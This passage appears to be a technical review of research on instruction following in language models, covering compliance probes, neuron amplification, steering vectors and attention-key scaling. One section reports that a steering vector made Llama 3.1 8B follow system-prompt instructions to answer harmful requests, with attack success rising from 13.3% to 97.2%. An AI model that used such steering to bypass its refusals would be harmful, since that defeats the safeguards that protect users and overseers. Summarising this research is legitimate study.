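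For each task, they paired prompts with ready-made responses, half of which obeyed the constraint. The other half were good responses to a different version of the request, such as a 20-word sentence paired with a prompt for a five-word one. The team ran the models on these pairs, stored the activations, and trained probes (simple classifiers) on them to predict whether the response complied. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

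General probes consistently did worse than separate probes for each task, which suggests that models don't represent compliance in the same way for every constraint. Probes trained on one task also transferred poorly to others, doing best on tasks that need similar skills.

The team then removed the information that one task's probe relied on and checked whether the probes for other tasks still worked. If all tasks shared a single mechanism, removing the information for any one of them should damage the probes for all the others. Only some pairs of tasks showed a dependency, and it often ran in one direction, so that removing task A's information damaged task B's probe but removing B's did not damage A's.

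The way tasks grouped together also varied by model. Character count was in a group by itself in Llama, but in Gemma it was grouped with word count and JSON format. But avoiding a word and avoiding toxicity were in the same group in all three models, possibly because both depend on keeping something out of the text.

This is good evidence that models represent compliance with different constraints differently, but weaker evidence about how they achieve compliance, because the ablations changed stored activations and measured the accuracy of the probes. No model generated an answer with the information removed. The probes also use directions in the activations, which combine many neurons, so two tasks with different directions could still share some neurons.

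Rocchetti and Ferrara draw another conclusion that their design can't support. Their probes performed no better than the baseline on the prompt and improved once the response began, which they interpret as a sign that models monitor constraints while writing instead of planning for them. But the team attached the responses in advance, so the activations on a prompt contain no information about whether a matching or a mismatched response comes next. The probes would have failed on the prompt however much the models plan. The result therefore doesn't help decide whether to change neurons while a model reads the prompt or while it writes.

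Sun and colleagues tested actual answers and reached a similar conclusion on the main question. The most important heads and neurons for their six constraints overlapped only to a limited extent. When they restored the 2,000 neurons selected for one constraint in the base model, compliance with that constraint usually recovered most, and the effects on the others were smaller. They describe a common template in which early neurons create a signal, heads pass it on and later neurons act on it, but the components partly differ between constraints. Such a template would also be consistent with the similar layer patterns Zhang and colleagues found, even if the neurons differ.

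If this is right, no single set of neurons is likely to improve all instruction following. An experimenter would need a separate set for each constraint, and a way to choose between the sets when a prompt contains several constraints. But both studies are about constraint compliance, so they don't show how much different kinds of task, such as summarising and solving sums, rely on the same components.

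### Why a needed neuron may offer no gain

Suppose a neuron helps a model to write in capitals when asked. In this invented example, an experimenter multiplies its activation by a factor $\alpha$ and measures how often the model complies:

| Factor $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Removing the neuron ($\alpha=0$) lowers instruction following by 30 percentage points compared with leaving it unchanged ($\alpha=1$), so the model clearly relies on it. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 gives no improvement because 1 is already the best value. The remaining 30% of failures have another cause, perhaps answers that begin in capitals and drift back to lower case after a quotation. Ablation compares only $\alpha=0$ with $\alpha=1$, so it doesn't show whether another value would work better than 1.

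There is a general reason to expect a flat curve around 1. Multiplying a neuron's activation by $\alpha$ has the same effect as multiplying its output vector by $\alpha$, and training has already adjusted that vector to reduce the loss $L$, the measure of error that training minimises. By the chain rule,

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1}=w_{\text{out},i}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out},i}}$$

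Once training has converged, the gradient on the right is close to zero, so making any one neuron slightly stronger or weaker barely changes the average loss over the training data. But if few of the examples contain, say, a ban on commas, a neuron's strength may work well for text in general and still be too low for that constraint. Developers also often stop training before it has fully converged. Adjusting neurons could therefore improve instruction following, but a drop in performance when a neuron is ablated doesn't show which adjustments would help.

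Adjusting a component may have little consistent effect even when removing it does matter. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that multiplying attention heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects on whether models complied with harmful requests, even for heads whose complete removal mattered.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting two weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a small open model, raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. Its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to chance. But training only the weights the team ranked highest, in sets of 100 to 8,192, also lowered accuracy to about 25%. Training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%.

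The damage caused by switching weights off was a poor guide to which ones were worth training here, but the experiment has gaps. The random comparison was run only once. The team ranked the trained weights by size and had shown only two of them to be critical. All the training runs used the same learning rate, so smaller steps might have avoided the collapse. The experiment also trained individual weights, which are much smaller units than neurons.

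The best sign that changing selected components can improve instruction following comes from Sun and colleagues. They copied the weights of the top 5% of heads and neurons from a tuned model into its base model, which then gained a substantial part of the tuned model's compliance. This shows what those weights contribute, but the modified base model doesn't improve on the tuned model.

A second experiment did improve instruction following. The team merged an instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model with one tuned for code, using its component scores to decide how much each model contributed to each head and neuron. The merged model scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 35.5% for the instruction-tuned model and 40.3% for a plain average of the two original models. Because merging changed weights throughout the network, the gain can't be credited to a small set of neurons. The main comparison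 also lacks a merge with shuffled scores, which would show whether it matters which components receive the instruction model's weights.

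## Setting frequently active neurons to chosen values

An experimenter can try to strengthen what neurons do by holding them at a value typical of the input they respond to, instead of switching them off. No published study appears to have done this to the neurons that SPARCOM selects and then scored the model's answers. The closest evidence comes from language-specific neurons, which researchers find with LAPE, the entropy method that inspired Zhang and colleagues. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether raising the activations of these neurons makes a model better at tasks in that language.

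### Fixed values on two tasks

The team used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). They trained each model on a task in English and tested it in languages for which it had seen no examples of the task. In XNLI, the model reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers a question by selecting a phrase from a passage.

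The paper selects neurons with LAPE and with its own method, Activation Probability 90p, which picks the neurons whose values most often exceed a 90th-percentile threshold in one language. Unlike LAPE, this method doesn't compare languages, so it can pick neurons that are often active on any text, as SPARCOM can. As printed, the formula uses each neuron's own 90th percentile, which every neuron exceeds about a tenth of the time. A useful ranking would need a threshold shared by many neurons, which the paper's wording suggests but doesn't state. LAPE and Activation Probability 90p picked largely different neurons.

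During each test, the team overwrote the activations of the neurons for the test language. Each neuron got its mean, 90th-percentile or 10th-percentile value from Wikipedia text in that language, or zero. The table gives a sample of the results, as accuracy on XNLI and as the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly on XQuAD:

| Test | Model | Selection | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
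|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Hindi | Llama | LAPE | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | Llama | LAPE | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | Mistral | 90p | 80.5 | 67.4 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 40.7 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | Llama | LAPE | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | Llama | LAPE | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | Llama | 90p | 56 | 61 | 56 | 55 | 50 |
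| XQuAD, Chinese | Mistral | LAPE | 47 | 24 | 0 | 14 | 24 |

There were 24 comparisons, one for each combination of task, language, model and selection method. Setting neurons to the mean value raised the score in five of them, and setting them to the 90th percentile did so in four. On XNLI, no value raised the score by more than 0.6 points. The largest gain in the study was from 56 to 61 on Chinese XQuAD, but the same treatment lowered Mistral Nemo's score from 47 to 46 and Llama's scores in Vietnamese and Hindi. One gain of that size among 24 comparisons is weak evidence that the treatment helps.

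Much of the collapse in Chinese was in the exact form of the answers. Setting Mistral Nemo's LAPE neurons to their mean halved the number of exact matches, but F1, which gives credit for partial overlap with the reference answer, fell only from 74.9 to 74.0. Setting them to the 90th percentile left no exact matches, yet F1 was still 61.6. The model apparently kept finding roughly the right part of the passage but returned too much or too little of it. An intervention can therefore leave most of a task intact and still stop the model from meeting a requirement on the answer's form.

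Setting LAPE neurons to zero lowered the exact-match score on XQuAD in all six comparisons, by 9 to 33 points. Mondal and colleagues write that setting the neurons to zero did little harm, but that is true only of the neurons from their own method. The models therefore seem to rely on the LAPE neurons, yet raising them mostly failed to help. Both results would be expected if the neurons' activations were already near their best values. However, the team didn't overwrite random neurons in the same way, so some of the loss may be damage that any such change would cause.

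Their explanation is that the neurons have several functions and also carry information needed for the task, which the fixed value erases. This is plausible, but a fixed value would erase information even from a neuron with only one function. If a neuron's activations on three tokens are 0, 6 and 1, replacing each with the mean of 2.3 removes the evidence that the neuron was most active on the second token. Multiplying them by 1.5 would give 0, 9 and 1.5, which keeps the pattern. The study didn't test multiplication, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

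The team also acknowledges that it left out attention heads, tested few languages and datasets, and took its neuron values from Wikipedia text, where neurons may behave differently than during a task.

### Training the same neurons

Mondal and colleagues also trained the language-specific neurons, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. To limit the change to chosen neurons, the team multiplied that product entry by entry with a mask $M$ of ones and zeros:

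$$W' = W + M\odot(BA)$$

They trained the English neurons, those for the test language, or both. The results for Llama on XNLI, with neurons selected by LAPE, hardly differed from those for ten random neurons per layer:

| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, task training only | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Test language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
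| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Random | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

This was a weak test of the neurons. Every run also trained the attention layers and the classifier that gives the final answer, and the team thinks training the attention layers was enough for the task by itself. The training examples were also all in English. A neuron specific to Hindi is mostly inactive on English text, and the gradient for its output vector is proportional to its activation, so training would have changed that vector very little. Training on Hindi examples might have given different results.

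### Choosing a language and doing better in it

A few months later, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, tried stronger values on more languages. They selected LAPE neurons for 18 languages in six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In their main setting, they fixed each neuron at its highest average activation on any sentence in a sample of the language it was selected for.

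On prompts that ask for a fact, this reliably shifted the models towards the chosen language. On average, it made the answer in that language more likely relative to the answer in the prompt's own language for more than 90% of prompts. But the measure counts any increase, however small, so the answer in the chosen language may still have been the less likely one. The measure also gives some odd results. For example, setting the English neurons to zero in the smaller Gemma model shifted every Indonesian prompt towards the English answer.

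Accuracy changed far less. Amplifying the neurons for the test's own language changed average accuracy by between −0.76 and +1.27 points, depending on the model and the test. Results were most consistent on Include-lite, a test of regional knowledge, where all six models gained between 0.16 and 1.02 points on average. Accuracy rose by up to 10% in some languages, including some with little training data. Amplifying the neurons for a different language usually lowered accuracy, by up to 7.2 points on average on XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning.

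Rahmanisa and colleagues also amplified neurons that were active on every sentence in a language, whether or not they were active in other languages. These neurons are probably the most similar to SPARCOM's of any in these studies. Amplifying them generally lowered task performance and often worsened translations. Amplifying the LAPE neurons gave better results, which is another reason to compare neuron activity across instructions before selecting neurons for any one instruction.

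In another experiment, the team used XWinograd both to select LAPE neurons and to test the effect of amplifying them. They found no sign of improvement, although using the same data for both would normally favour the method. They note that XWinograd has far fewer tokens than their usual data, which makes the selection less reliable. SPARCOM works from one instruction at a time, so its selection would be even less reliable.

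Translation shows most clearly what amplification can do, because there the language is part of what the user asks for. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, had earlier selected the neurons whose average activation best separates one language from five others, and fixed them at their median value for that language. Both teams asked models to translate from English, with prompts that either named the target language or left it out. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation:

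| Model and target language | Not named, before | Not named, after | Named, before | Named, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, German | 2.6 | 17.7 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Indonesian | 1.1 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 23.4 |

Setting the neurons to chosen values made up for much of the missing instruction, but naming the language in the prompt worked better for German and French. When the prompt already named the language, setting the neurons as well made the German and French translations worse but improved the Indonesian ones. Results were mixed across the other languages and models.

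When the prompt named German as the target language, activating the German neurons slightly improved compliance, raising the share of Llama-2's answers in German from 96% to 99%, but the translations got worse. When Kojima and colleagues asked for Japanese instead, activating the German neurons rarely overrode the instruction, and only 2% of the answers were in German.

### Better selection and better strengths

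Defenders of the approach could object, with some reason, that these experiments chose the neurons and the values crudely. Mondal and colleagues list activation statistics for each language. For Hindi in Llama 3.1, the mean is −0.27, the 10th percentile is −0.68 and the 90th percentile is 0.14. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so they probably recorded the gate product before applying Swish. A gate product of −0.27 leaves a neuron nearly closed, so setting a neuron to its mean may often have done nothing to strengthen it. But neurons selected for Hindi may well have higher means on Hindi text than these overall figures.

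Kojima and colleagues found that changing more neurons made the target language more common in the generated text, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. Beyond that, the text got worse, and eventually the sentences became incoherent.

Their results also show that a search for frequently active neurons can miss useful ones. They selected the 1,000 neurons with the strongest positive link to a language and the 1,000 with the strongest negative link, whose values drop when the model reads that language. For Chinese in BLOOM, a multilingual model, activating the positive group produced Chinese text in only 1% of samples, while fixing the negative group at its typical values for Chinese produced it in 89%. SPARCOM's threshold would exclude neurons that matter because their activity drops.

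In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) switched off neurons specific to a domain in two multimodal models, which take images as well as text, but did not set them to chosen values. They adapted LAPE to five kinds of image, including medical scans and street scenes, and tested the models on questions about them. Accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +4.5 points. Mondal and colleagues cite the paper for a 10% gain in accuracy from manipulating such neurons, but the 10% in its abstract is described as a "change", not a gain.

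Switching off the medical neurons in the language part of one model, InstructBLIP, produced the largest increase, raising its accuracy on medical questions from 28.1% to 32.6%. The experiment included no accuracy comparison with random neurons, so the cause of the increase is uncertain. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that a neuron that helps with one task can harm another. Raising the activation of every neuron that is active on a task could therefore strengthen harmful ones too.

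In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) found a small benefit from multiplying the activations of certain GPT-2 neurons, rather than setting them to fixed values. They chose neurons that were more active on a task than on neutral text. On five tasks where the model had given the correct token a probability below 0.07, amplification raised that probability by 27.85% on average and by 70.3% at best. These gains are relative, so even the largest would raise a probability of 0.07 only to 0.12. Tasks with higher starting probabilities gained less, which is likely with a relative measure because a probability of 0.5, for example, can at most double. Amplifying the arithmetic neurons also lowered the model's poetry score by 8 to 12 points.

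Choosing neurons by their effect on the model's output, instead of by how often they are active, has produced larger gains. In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) doubled the activations of neurons chosen this way in GPT-2-XL. This strengthened the model's preference for the expected pronoun on new sentences, while doubling random neurons did almost nothing. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), doubling the activations of ten neurons made a Qwen3 model correct more false premises in users' questions. The failures with frequently active neurons therefore don't prove that neurons in general can't be useful for controlling a model.

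### From languages to instructions

Instruction-specific neurons may behave like language-specific ones, since similar measurements identify both kinds and, in dense models, both cluster in the early and late layers. But the main negative result for language-specific neurons does not carry over directly. Mondal and colleagues raised the values of neurons tied to Hindi and tested whether the model got better at judging statements written in Hindi. Those neurons appear to process the language, while the test measured reasoning. Raising the values of neurons tied to summarising and then grading the model's summaries would be a more direct test, because it would measure the task the neurons are tied to. The XNLI models also chose among three labels through a trained classifier, so that half of the study doesn't test whether models follow instructions in free text.

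Translation is a closer parallel, since the target language is a requirement on the answer. But a language is unusually easy to hold constant. Almost every word of a German answer is German, so a fixed value that favours German can suit the whole answer. A limit of 50 words requires different behaviour at the tenth word and at the fiftieth, which a fixed value can't produce. A ban on commas or a requirement to write entirely in capitals is more like a language, because it applies in the same way throughout the answer.

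Instructions may also depend more on several components working together. Sun and colleagues traced constraint compliance from early neurons through attention heads to late neurons, and found that the late neurons' output vectors promote words typical of the particular instruction. Forcing such neurons on could make a model use those words without following the instruction. Something similar happened when Kojima and colleagues activated the German neurons in XGLM, a small multilingual model, which then tended to write the word "Deutsch" instead of a translation.

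If the parallel with translation holds, amplifying instruction-specific neurons is most likely to help when the prompt is vague or the model has largely missed what it asks for. A well-tuned model given a clear instruction would benefit less, and the German results suggest that its answers could get worse even as it follows the instruction more closely.

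## Adding a steering vector to a whole layer

An experimenter can also add a steering vector, calculated from examples, to a whole layer without first finding instruction-specific neurons. If this improves instruction following as much as adjusting selected neurons does, finding the neurons has little practical value, even if it helps explain the model. Both methods also have to work better than an improved prompt, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

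### Computing and adding the vector

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, calculated steering vectors for constraints of the kind that IFEval checks. They wrote each request in two versions, for example a plain request for facts about Lionel Messi and the same request with the facts in valid JSON. They ran the model on both and recorded the residual stream at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt. The steering direction is the average difference over $N$ such pairs, rescaled to length 1:

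$$v_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x^{+}_{i,l}-x_{i,l}\big),\qquad u_l=\frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l\rVert}$$

Here $x^{+}$ comes from the version with the instruction and $x$ from the version without it. Averaging over many requests removes most of what is peculiar to each one and leaves what the instruction adds. When the model answers a new request, the experimenter adds the direction at every token with strength $c$:

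$$\tilde x_l = x_l + c\,u_l$$

Adding a steering vector to a whole layer works like adding one neuron with output vector $u_l$ and activation $c$. In the unmodified model, many neurons and attention heads in earlier layers may jointly produce the same direction, so we can't tell from a successful steering vector which neurons matter.

For format constraints, Stolfo and colleagues set the strength separately at each token:

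$$c=\bar z - x_l\cdot u_l$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of $x^{+}\cdot u_l$ over the prompts with the instruction. Because $u_l$ has length 1, the steered activation always has a component of exactly $\bar z$ along it. If $\bar z$ is 5, a token that starts at 1 gets 4 added and a token that starts at 6 gets 1 subtracted. The rule prevents the experimenter from pushing far beyond normal values. But it also erases any differences between tokens along that direction, as setting a neuron to a fixed value does.

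The team tried several layers for each format constraint and kept the one with the best compliance on a validation set. They rejected layers where steering produced text with very low perplexity, which can be a sign of repetition, and didn't steer at all if no layer helped. The validation set had only eight examples per constraint, so a single answer could change compliance by 12.5 percentage points, and chance probably decided some of the choices.

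### Format, length and particular words

Stolfo and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. When the prompt left out the instruction, the models met the format constraints about 10% of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence that needed no comma. Steering raised this to roughly 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, compliance was already between 60% and 90%, and steering clearly improved it in two of the four models.

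Results varied widely between constraints. On constraints about capital and lower-case letters, Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma complied more often with steering alone than with the written instruction alone. But steering did little for the requirement to end with a given sentence, probably because the sentence changes from prompt to prompt and averaging across prompts loses it.

To control length, the team computed a vector from requests to be brief and varied its strength. Phi-3's answer to one request for a film plot shrank from 324 words without steering to 203 at a strength of 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. At strength 20, the vector also helped Phi-3 keep to limits of one to five sentences when the prompt stated them. The vector makes answers shorter but carries no information about the particular limit.

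The team also computed a separate vector for each exact number of sentences from one to five. When the prompt stated the number, adding the matching vector significantly improved compliance for four of the five. The direction is the same at every token, so presumably the model does the counting itself and the vector strengthens its representation of the target number. Adding a fixed direction can therefore help even when a constraint requires the model to behave differently as the answer goes on.

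In their experiment on banned words, Stolfo and colleagues first computed vectors from requests to leave out a word, but these vectors often made the model more likely to use it. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better. An instruction-specific neuron that is active on "do not mention fish" might likewise promote the word "fish", and amplifying it would then make the model break the constraint.

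GPT-4o judged quality by answering yes-or-no questions about how well each response served the original request. Steering for format usually lowered the score slightly, about as much as adding the instruction in words did, because a constraint can make an answer less complete whichever method is used to impose it.

Vectors from the tuned Gemma models also improved compliance in their base versions. In the smaller base model, they worked better than vectors computed from that model. The base model's later layers can apparently act on these directions, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that early neurons create a signal for later components to use. These results don't show that the vectors add anything the tuned model lacks.

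### Matching the strength to the token

A written instruction does not affect every token equally. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations on the same answer with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength at each token from its current activation:

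$$\tilde x_l = x_l + \alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot x_l+b)\,z_l$$

Training determines the direction $z_l$, the weights $w$ and the number $b$, while $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The training data were the model's own answers to prompts with the instruction, after the team had removed answers that broke the constraint. The table gives compliance with the format constraints, as percentages averaged over constraint types, including Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun of the earlier method:

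| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' vector | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Strength set per token | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction and Stolfo's vector | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Instruction and strength set per token | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

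The written instruction alone beat either kind of steering alone, except in Mistral, where variable-strength steering did slightly better. Combining the instruction with variable-strength steering gave the best results, 7 to 24 points above the instruction alone, but an automatic grader rated the combined answers as less coherent than those from the instruction alone in all four models. The drop in coherence was 0.2 points out of 100 in the larger Gemma and 6 points in Mistral, from 81.5 to 75.5.

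Training alone doesn't explain the difference, because a vector trained in the same way but added with constant strength reached only 10.7% to 19.0% without the instruction. However, Heyman and Vandeputte didn't tune that strength. Setting instruction-specific neurons to the same value for every token may have the same weakness.

### Oversteering

Strengthening the vector improves compliance only up to a point. As with a single neuron, doubling the strength squares the factor by which the vector directly multiplies a token's unnormalised probability, so a factor of three becomes nine. This happens at every position, whether or not the token belongs there, so if the vector is too strong, the model chooses tokens that don't fit the sentence.

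Stolfo and colleagues found several forms of this oversteering. Vectors meant to make a model put a title in angle brackets sometimes made it repeat "<<<". A steered Phi-3 wrote a story in capitals, as intended, but kept repeating the same few sentences. In another answer, it listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen colonies. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that vectors computed from average differences made text less fluent as their strength rose. In one of its examples of oversteering, the model is asked how to define art and describes its own deep sadness.

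IFEval can miss such damage. For example, Stolfo and colleagues note that its test for sections passes an answer whose sections are empty.

### Weakening the change when it goes too far

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, present DIRECTER, which adjusts its steering strength at every token. It changes the key-value cache rather than adding a vector to the residual stream. The cache stores a key and a value for each earlier token in every attention layer, and the match between the current token's query and a stored key determines how much attention the earlier token gets. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, which multiplies their attention scores by 100 before the softmax. An instruction token with a positive score then tends to dominate, while one with a negative score gets almost no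 attention.

At each step, DIRECTER computes the next token with and without this change. It accepts the change if

$$p(\text{token preferred with steering})\;\ge\;0.5\;p(\text{token preferred without steering})$$

where both probabilities come from the unsteered model. Suppose the unsteered model gives its favourite token a probability of 0.40. DIRECTER accepts a different token only if the unsteered model gave it at least 0.20. Otherwise, it stops steering the half of the layers where steering has the least influence and tries again, going from 32 layers to 16, 8 and so on. If no version passes, it uses the unsteered prediction. The method can therefore only tip the balance between tokens that the model already considers likely.

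The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks: IFEval, LIFBench, which tests instructions about long texts, and GSM8K-Format, which combines school mathematics with format requirements. The comparison included two earlier methods, PASTA, which suppresses attention to everything except the instruction, and SpotLight, which guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. This is a selection of the results, in percent:

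| Method | IFEval, prompt level | LIFBench, several documents | GSM8K-Format, format | GSM8K-Format, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.5 | 40.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Instruction between asterisks | 75.3 | 44.9 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 74.8 | 42.2 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5 | 47.8 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3 | 38.8 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 51.7 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

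PASTA oversteered the model, which achieved almost perfect formatting but gave correct answers less often, by 20 points. DIRECTER improved both. Across the study's seven scores, it gained an average of 6.5 points over the plain prompt, although two-thirds of that gain came from the formatting and multi-document scores. On IFEval, its gains in other models ranged from 0.3 points in Llama 3.2 1B to 3.2 points in Qwen2.5 3B.

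The plausibility check seems to matter a lot. When Kang and Kim steered a fixed number of layers throughout, steering a few helped slightly, but steering more made performance drop steeply. Targeting the instruction also matters, but less than one might expect. DIRECTER raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%, averaged over IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level scores, while scaling the keys of random prompt tokens still raised it to 79.2%.

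DIRECTER generates about 16% fewer tokens per second than the unmodified model. It also requires the instruction to be identified within the prompt. For the main IFEval test, Kang and Kim used another language model to rewrite the prompts so that the instruction was separate from the task.

### A direction that makes models yield to prompts

A direction linked to obeying prompts does not necessarily improve compliance with constraints. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how models express ten human values, such as security and achievement. For each value, they averaged the residual stream over answers that expressed it and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. They did this separately for answers to ordinary prompts and for answers written under a system prompt that told the model to prioritise the value.

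Subtracting the ordinary vector from the prompted one leaves what the system prompt adds. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, so the team averaged them into one vector. Adding this vector made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to follow system-prompt instructions to answer harmful requests. On one benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2%.

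The team then added the same vector while the models answered IFEval prompts:

| Model | No steering | Weight 4 | Weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.209 | 0.092 | 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.304 |

In this test, Han and colleagues steered the whole residual stream instead of selected neurons, using a direction derived from prompts about values, not from IFEval's constraints. The result is therefore not evidence against modifying instruction-specific neurons.

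Their explanation is that the vector makes a model more ready to comply but gives it no new skills. That would account for a lack of improvement, but not for Llama losing half its score. Its compliance with punctuation constraints fell from 0.818 to 0.379 at weight 8. Oversteering is a more likely cause, and the same weight may push one model much harder than another. The IFEval test did not compare the vector with a random one of equal length, so the damage may not be specific to this direction. Llama's unsteered score is also far below the 73.5% that Kang and Kim measured for the same model, which suggests the two studies used different prompts or scoring.

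### Steering against a better prompt

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with several steering methods on five constraints: lower case only, a single sentence, no commas, a question at the end, and the closing words "Hope this helps!". They computed the steering directions from 1,014 questions with and without the instruction. In all three models, prompting achieved higher compliance than every steering method they report. But the steered models received only the question, so the results don't show whether steering helps when the prompt also includes the instruction.

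Kang and Kim did compare DIRECTER with better prompts, which recovered part of its gain. Putting asterisks around the instruction raised Llama 3.1 8B's prompt-level IFEval score by 1.8 points, a third of DIRECTER's improvement, with almost no extra computation. The asterisks lowered the scores of all three Qwen2.5 models by about two points. Adding worked examples matched DIRECTER on GSM8K-Format and slightly beat it on IFEval in Qwen2.5 3B, but reduced performance on two of the three LIFBench tasks.

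The prompting baselines for DIRECTER don't include stating the instruction twice, and Stolfo and colleagues didn't try this either. It would be a useful control because repeating an instruction, like DIRECTER, gives it more weight. A method that modifies selected neurons should be compared with a carefully prompted model, and then with the same model plus a steering vector whose strength varies by token.

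## Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

SPARCOM and most of the methods behind the fixed-value experiments select neurons by their activity. An experimenter can instead select components by how changing them affects the output. Researchers have repeatedly found that the place where a model carries information is not always the best place to change its behaviour, which supports this second approach.

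### The gap between locating and editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined this gap using 652 simple facts that GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They located each fact in the model with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. A larger recovery in the probability of the right answer indicates that those layers carry more of the fact. The team then edited single layers with ROME, a method that changes some of a feed-forward layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

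Edits worked no better at the layers identified by tracing. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the team also tested three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

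Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing may also give the wrong location for the fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that researchers have no independent record of where a model stores its knowledge, and introduces a testbed that fixes the location before the model sees the data. It also cites later work in which success at making models forget did not depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods selected. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) is more favourable to localisation. It proposes that robust edits should target the layers that look a fact up, not the components that later extract it for the output.

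Causal tracing measures how restoring activations affects the output, but ROME changes weights. To find good places for a particular change, an experimenter therefore needs to measure the effect of that same change.

Even then, the results can differ greatly between models. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations in which a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong and everything else right. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, 70% to 100% of these errors arose in the last quarter of the layers, depending on the model and the type of problem. Subtracting a "minus" direction at the layers responsible flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs. Phi-4 had the most sharply located errors and was the hardest to steer. About 15 of its layers write the sign, and its output favors the wrong one by a wide margin.

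Agarwal and colleagues also argue that layers that always push towards a minus are easier to steer than layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Their results for Llama 3.3 70B don't fit this well, because its main layer is an amplifier, yet it produced the 93%. Phi-4's redundancy and wide margins seem a better explanation. In Llama, the same subtraction also spoiled 131 of 138 correct minus signs in one type of problem, so it removed minus signs whether or not they were errors.

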